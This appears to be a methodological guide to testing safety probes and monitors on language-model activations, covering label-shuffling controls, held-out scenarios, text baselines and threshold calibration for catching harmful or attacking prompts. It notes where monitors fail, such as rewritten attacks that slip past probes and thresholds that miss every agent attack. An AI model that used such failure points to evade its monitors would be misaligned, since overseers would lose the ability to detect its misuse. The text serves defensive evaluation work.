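A probe that ranks new inputs fairly well can still fail if the team keeps its old threshold. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and applied it to OR-Bench. Toxic requests there generally received lower scores, so the threshold caught only 19% to 34% of them.

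## Running the check on a probe, step by step

Suppose a team has trained a linear probe with 3,584 weights on 2,000 labelled conversations and wants to know how far to trust it. There are ten conversations for each of 200 scenarios, such as a landlord asking how to get into a tenant's email account. All ten are harmful in 100 of the scenarios and harmless in the other 100.

The six steps below combine published tests, but the combination is not an established standard. Steps 1, 4, 5 and 6 resemble the protocol in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad, 2026), which tested whether the activations of five language models distinguish exam subjects that mainly require knowledge from those that mainly require reasoning. Zare assembled a similar set of controls for brain recordings.

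### Steps 1 to 3: fixing the pipeline and measuring its capacity

In step 1, the team lists every choice that depends on the labels, along with the rule for making it. It sets aside 40 scenarios, half of them harmful, so that the final test includes new scenarios. It trains on eight conversations from each of the other 160 scenarios and holds out the remaining two. That gives 1,280 training conversations, 320 test conversations from familiar scenarios and 400 from new ones. The team chooses the layer and the strength of the ridge penalty by cross-validation within the training conversations, leaving out whole scenarios each time. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of AI agents that other agents talk into leaking information, likewise chooses the probe's layer using only the training part of each split.

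In step 2, the team assigns each of the 1,280 training conversations a label by coin flip, trains the probe on these labels and records the training accuracy. It does this five times, keeping the layer and penalty it chose for the real labels. If it chose them again using the random labels, no setting would predict the held-out coin flips better than chance, and the selection rule would probably pick the strongest penalty because that produces the fewest confident mistakes. The team would then be measuring a probe it doesn't use. If the probe is trained without a penalty or early stopping, the team can skip the experiment, because 3,584 weights can fit any labels on 1,280 examples in general position.

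Step 3 repeats this with less capacity. The team can strengthen the penalty or keep only the directions along which the activations vary most. By the least-squares formula, an unpenalised probe on the 640 strongest directions would fit about 84% of the coin flips, one on 128 directions about 63%, and one on 32 directions about 56%. The team plots these figures beside the real probe's cross-validated AUROC. If the AUROC stays level while random-label fit drops from 100% to 63%, the team can switch to the smaller probe, and a high training score on the real labels becomes evidence of a pattern. If the AUROC drops too, the probe may depend on weak directions or may need to memorize rare cases, and the team can't tell which from the plot.

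Collecting more data also lowers random-label fit, but its source matters. With 20,000 conversations from the same 200 scenarios, the team would train on 12,800, and the full probe would fit about 73% of coin-flip labels. A probe that relies on scenario identity would still have only 160 labels to memorize. If conversations from the same scenario had nearly identical activations, Cover's theorem implies that even a probe on 128 directions could almost certainly fit any labelling of the 160 scenarios. A low fit to labels assigned at random to each conversation therefore doesn't rule out a probe that has memorized scenarios.

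### Steps 4 and 5: shuffling labels and labelling scenarios at random

In step 4, the team shuffles the labels among whole scenarios, reruns the entire pipeline and scores the resulting probe on the 40 new scenarios. This time the team chooses the layer and penalty again after every shuffle, because the real score benefited from that choice.

The shuffled AUROCs will vary more than they would with 400 independent test conversations. If conversations from the same scenario get similar scores, the test in effect compares 20 scenarios with 20 others. The shuffled AUROCs then have a standard deviation of about 0.09, and one in twenty exceeds 0.65. The team could reduce the standard deviation to about 0.04 by rotating all 200 scenarios through the test set in five groups, but this would take five times as much computation.

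Step 5 is the control task. The team gives each scenario one random label, trains a probe on those labels with the real probe's layer and penalty, and scores it on the 320 other conversations from familiar scenarios. A high score means the probe can recognise scenarios. The team also gives each new scenario its own random label and scores the probe on those. The AUROC there should average 0.5. If it doesn't, test labels have probably leaked into training.

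Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad show how much the way the data are split and the labels shuffled can matter. As a control, they divided 16 exam subjects into two groups by alphabetical order and trained a probe to tell the groups apart. When the training and test data both contained questions from every subject, the probe's macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the two groups) was 0.802, and shuffling the labels question by question gave a p-value of 0.0001. When they held out whole subjects and shuffled the labels by subject, the macro-F1 was 0.574 and the p-value was 0.228.

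### Step 6: new scenarios, another source and a text-only baseline

The last step is to score the real probe on the 40 new scenarios and on a dataset that other people collected. If that dataset contains only harmful conversations, an AUROC can't be computed from it alone. David and Fomin (2026) solve this in *Prompted to Discriminate* by comparing the harmful examples in each dataset with one shared pool of harmless ones.

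Like scenarios, attack techniques can recur across examples. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for prompts that try to extract an application's hidden instructions. One simple detector used the probabilities the language model gave to the last 20 input tokens. On Llama 4 Scout, its AUROC was 0.983 on familiar data and 0.986 when the hidden instructions were new, but 0.557 when the attacks were new. Holding out only the hidden instructions would have missed this failure. If the 200 scenarios share a handful of attack techniques, the team should hold out techniques as well.

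The team also trains a text-only baseline on counts of short character sequences from the same training conversations and scores it on the same test data. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad reduced both the activations and the text to 64 features and used the same classifier on both. On the real division into knowledge and reasoning, the activations scored only 0.017 to 0.070 higher in macro-F1, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models.

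A baseline needs its own tuning. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe reached a median AUROC of only 0.81 on a group of public datasets where earlier researchers had reached at least 0.94 with logistic regression. They attribute the gap to training settings that suited much larger probes. Comparing the complex designs with this linear probe would have made them look better than they were.

### Three possible outcomes

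All the numbers in this table are invented to illustrate three patterns. "Familiar" means other conversations from the training scenarios.

| Test | Sound probe | Scenario memorizer | Shortcut learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2: training accuracy on coin flips | 97% | 98% | 66% |
| Step 5: AUROC on familiar scenarios, one coin flip each | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Real labels: AUROC on familiar scenarios | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
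| Real labels: AUROC on new scenarios | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Step 4: shuffles that scored at least as well | 0 of 999 | 193 of 999 | 0 of 999 |
| Text-only baseline: AUROC on new scenarios | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Real labels: AUROC on another source | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Text-only baseline: AUROC on another source | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

If the results match the first pattern, the team can say that the probe ranks harmful conversations above harmless ones in new scenarios and in one other source, and does so better than a classifier that only counts characters. The high random-label fit and high control score show that the probe could have memorized the scenarios, but the results on new scenarios show that it learned something more general.

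The memorizer's results don't support any claim beyond its training scenarios. Its p-value of 0.194 doesn't prove that it learned nothing else, because 40 scenarios are too few to detect a weak signal. The team can find out how strong a signal must be for the test to detect it by planting an artificial signal of known strength in the activations and rerunning the test. When Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad did this at one layer, their test missed a difference of two standard deviations in all ten attempts and a difference of four in five of ten. To improve this probe, the team needs more scenarios, not more conversations from the same ones.

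The shortcut learner has the lowest random-label fit of the three and passes every test until it is tested on data from another source. The team could use it on data like its own, but the text-only baseline does just as well there. Before concluding that the probe learned a shortcut, the team should relabel a sample from the other source using the rules it used for its own data, because the other dataset's annotators may have defined "harmful" differently.

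Real results will often be less clear. For example, a probe might lose half its advantage on new scenarios and still do better than the baseline. In that case the team should report the lower score.

### How many repetitions, and what they cost

Steps 2 and 5 estimate averages, so a few repetitions are enough. At a random-label fit of 63%, results from separate sets of coin flips would vary by about 1.7 percentage points, and the average of five would be accurate to about one point. For step 5, twenty sets of scenario labels would also show how much the control score varies.

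Step 4 takes more runs because it estimates how often a rare result occurs. If the true p-value is 0.05, 99 shuffles will usually give an estimate between 0.01 and 0.09, and 999 will usually give one between 0.036 and 0.064. Published studies often use far fewer. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) used 20 shuffles in most of its label-shuffling checks and three where computing was limited, though three shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.25.

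With so few shuffles, adding 1 to both the count and the total also matters. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculate that a researcher who divides the unadjusted count by 20 and treats any result up to 0.05 as significant will get a false positive 9.5% of the time instead of 5%.

More shuffles can't make up for too few scenarios. Ten scenarios, five harmful and five harmless, have only 252 possible labellings. If swapping the names of the two classes doesn't change the score, the p-value can't go below 1/126, or about 0.008.

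The language model has to process each conversation only once. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving the activations to disk when training probes on a single layer. For a model with 28 layers, saving one averaged vector per layer for each of 2,000 conversations takes about 0.4 gigabytes. Steps 2, 3 and 5 then require fewer than a hundred short training runs.

Step 4 takes the most computation. Trying 28 layers and five penalties with five-fold cross-validation takes 700 training runs per shuffle, or about 700,000 for 999 shuffles. At one second each, that is eight days on a single processor. The team can shorten this by using ridge regression, which reuses one matrix per layer and penalty for all the shuffles, or by considering fewer layers from the start. Zare ran a whole set of controls on five pretrained encoders on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

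### Changes for fine-tuned classifiers and reward models

A fine-tuned classifier has no saved activations to reuse, so every repetition takes as much compute as the original training. Even 19 shuffles would multiply the total training compute by 20. A team with a limited budget should start with step 6, which needs no retraining if the team held out the scenarios from the start. It could then do one run with scenario coin flips and one with conversation coin flips, recording the training accuracy after every pass through the data.

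For a reward model, the score is the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. All pairs that share a prompt or a response should stay on the same side of the split. The control task can use a random ranking of the language models that wrote the responses, as in the PRISM example. A single random label per prompt makes no sense because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. The simplest baseline always ranks the longer response higher. In step 6, the new scenarios are new prompts and responses from new language models.

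### Why there is no universal pass mark

The same unpenalised probe fits 100% of coin-flip labels on 1,280 examples and about 68% on 20,000, so a cap on random-label fit would mostly reward teams for having more data. A minimum AUROC has a similar problem, because 0.65 is barely distinguishable from chance on 40 new scenarios but would be clear evidence of a signal on 400.

How much each kind of error matters also depends on the use. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by a weighted error that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. In an earlier version, the ratio was 50 to 1. An attention probe ranked third of 15 monitors under the earlier weighting, although it missed 92% of attacks in very long documents. It missed 88% of them under the final weighting and ranked ninth of 16.

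A monitor with an excellent AUROC can still be unusable as an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that use tools. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out an attack. Two monitors on the same benchmark had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data, at thresholds meant to give 10%.

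Gao does give one minimum that applies to any monitor whose threshold comes from a sample of harmless cases. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the false-alarm rate is at most α, a team needs at least

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

independent harmless cases. For 95% confidence and a 5% false-alarm rate, m is 59. The team sets the threshold at the highest score among the 59. If more than 5% of harmless cases scored above that threshold, the chance of drawing 59 in a row that didn't would have been less than 5%. A 1% limit takes 299 cases and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995.

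Conversations from the same scenario aren't independent, so the team in the example should count scenarios instead. Only 20 of its 40 new scenarios are harmless, and even a 10% limit on false alarms requires 29 harmless ones. The team could claim that the probe ranks conversations well, but not that any threshold keeps false alarms under 10%. Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases on another benchmark and set no threshold. The formula also assumes that conversations in deployment come from the same source as the calibration cases, and it guarantees nothing about missed attacks.

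### What developers report

Google's paper on the Gemini probes gives the most detailed public account of how a developer evaluates a production monitor. Kramár and colleagues report error rates separately for nine kinds of test data. The probe they selected for further experiments raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but on 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. It missed 3% of attacks in long documents and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points, kept the one with the lowest validation error, and estimated how much the result would vary with a different set of 100. They also found that 1,711 of 2,147 long attack prompts matched requests in the training data, and excluded those from a clean evaluation set.

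The paper reports no random-label fit, shuffled-label test or control task. Its more complex probes could probably fit random labels, because their first layer has 100 units and so has more weights than the 3,175 training examples if each activation vector has at least 32 numbers. But all the test sets differ by design from the training data, so the results are more direct evidence of performance in use than a capacity measurement would be. A control task could still help explain the results, for instance by showing how easily the probes recognise recurring requests.

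Other developers also concentrate on held-out errors. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025) describes OpenAI's experiments with probes on a version of GPT-4o. For a probe that detected wrong answers, Tillman and Mossing kept all answers to the same question on one side of the split. They tested moderation probes across languages and across chat and plain text, and compared these probes with asking the language model directly.

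Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) chose thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the false-alarm rate to rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38%. The follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), compared a linear probe with separate classifiers after setting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe then flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers, so matching their false-alarm rates on one dataset did not match them on another.

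An average across datasets can also hide a failure on one of them. David and Fomin tested whether adding a short instruction after the user's message made probes more accurate. One instruction told the model to read the message carefully. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the AUROC on the Mosscap dataset from 83 to 63 points, but the average AUROC changed by less than half a point because gains on other datasets offset the loss.

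Some research papers on probes include random-label checks, usually as held-out scores. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels, leaves the test labels unchanged and adds a text-only baseline. It correctly uses the shuffled score to test whether performance depends on the link between labels and activations.
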